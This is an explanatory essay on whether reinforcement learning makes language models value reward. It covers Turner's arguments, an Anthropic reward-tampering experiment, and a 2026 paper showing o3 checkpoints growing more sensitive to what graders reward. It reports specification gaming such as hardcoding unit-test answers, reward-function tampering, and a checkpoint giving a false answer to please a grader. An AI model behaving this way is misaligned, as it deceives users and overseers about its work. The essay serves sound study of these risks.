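Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reinforcement learning does not make agents value reward for its own sake. In a later post on the site turntrout, he says that people who take reward hacking as evidence that models want reward are confusing two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, for example by hardcoding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal itself, and would choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner thinks nearly all observed hacking is specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

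Turner has given up his 2022 argument that an agent could not come to value reward early in training because it would not yet have the concept. Language models read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. A system would prove him wrong if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal.

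The best evidence on the other side comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the alternative, and the second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points.

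In checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, this gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders reward honesty. In one test, a late checkpoint answered 4 to a request for a random odd number that came with a stray note implying that a grader rewarded even ones.

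These results make it hard to argue that training leaves models indifferent to their graders. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because the model that answered 4 didn't try to interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also includes models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They add that hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward.

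A finite run may give less protection against a model that works out what its grader rewards than against one that learns a habit of skipping tests. The model learns that habit only if training samples and reinforces it, but a model that works out what its grader rewards could exploit faults that training never sampled, a possibility Gwern raised.
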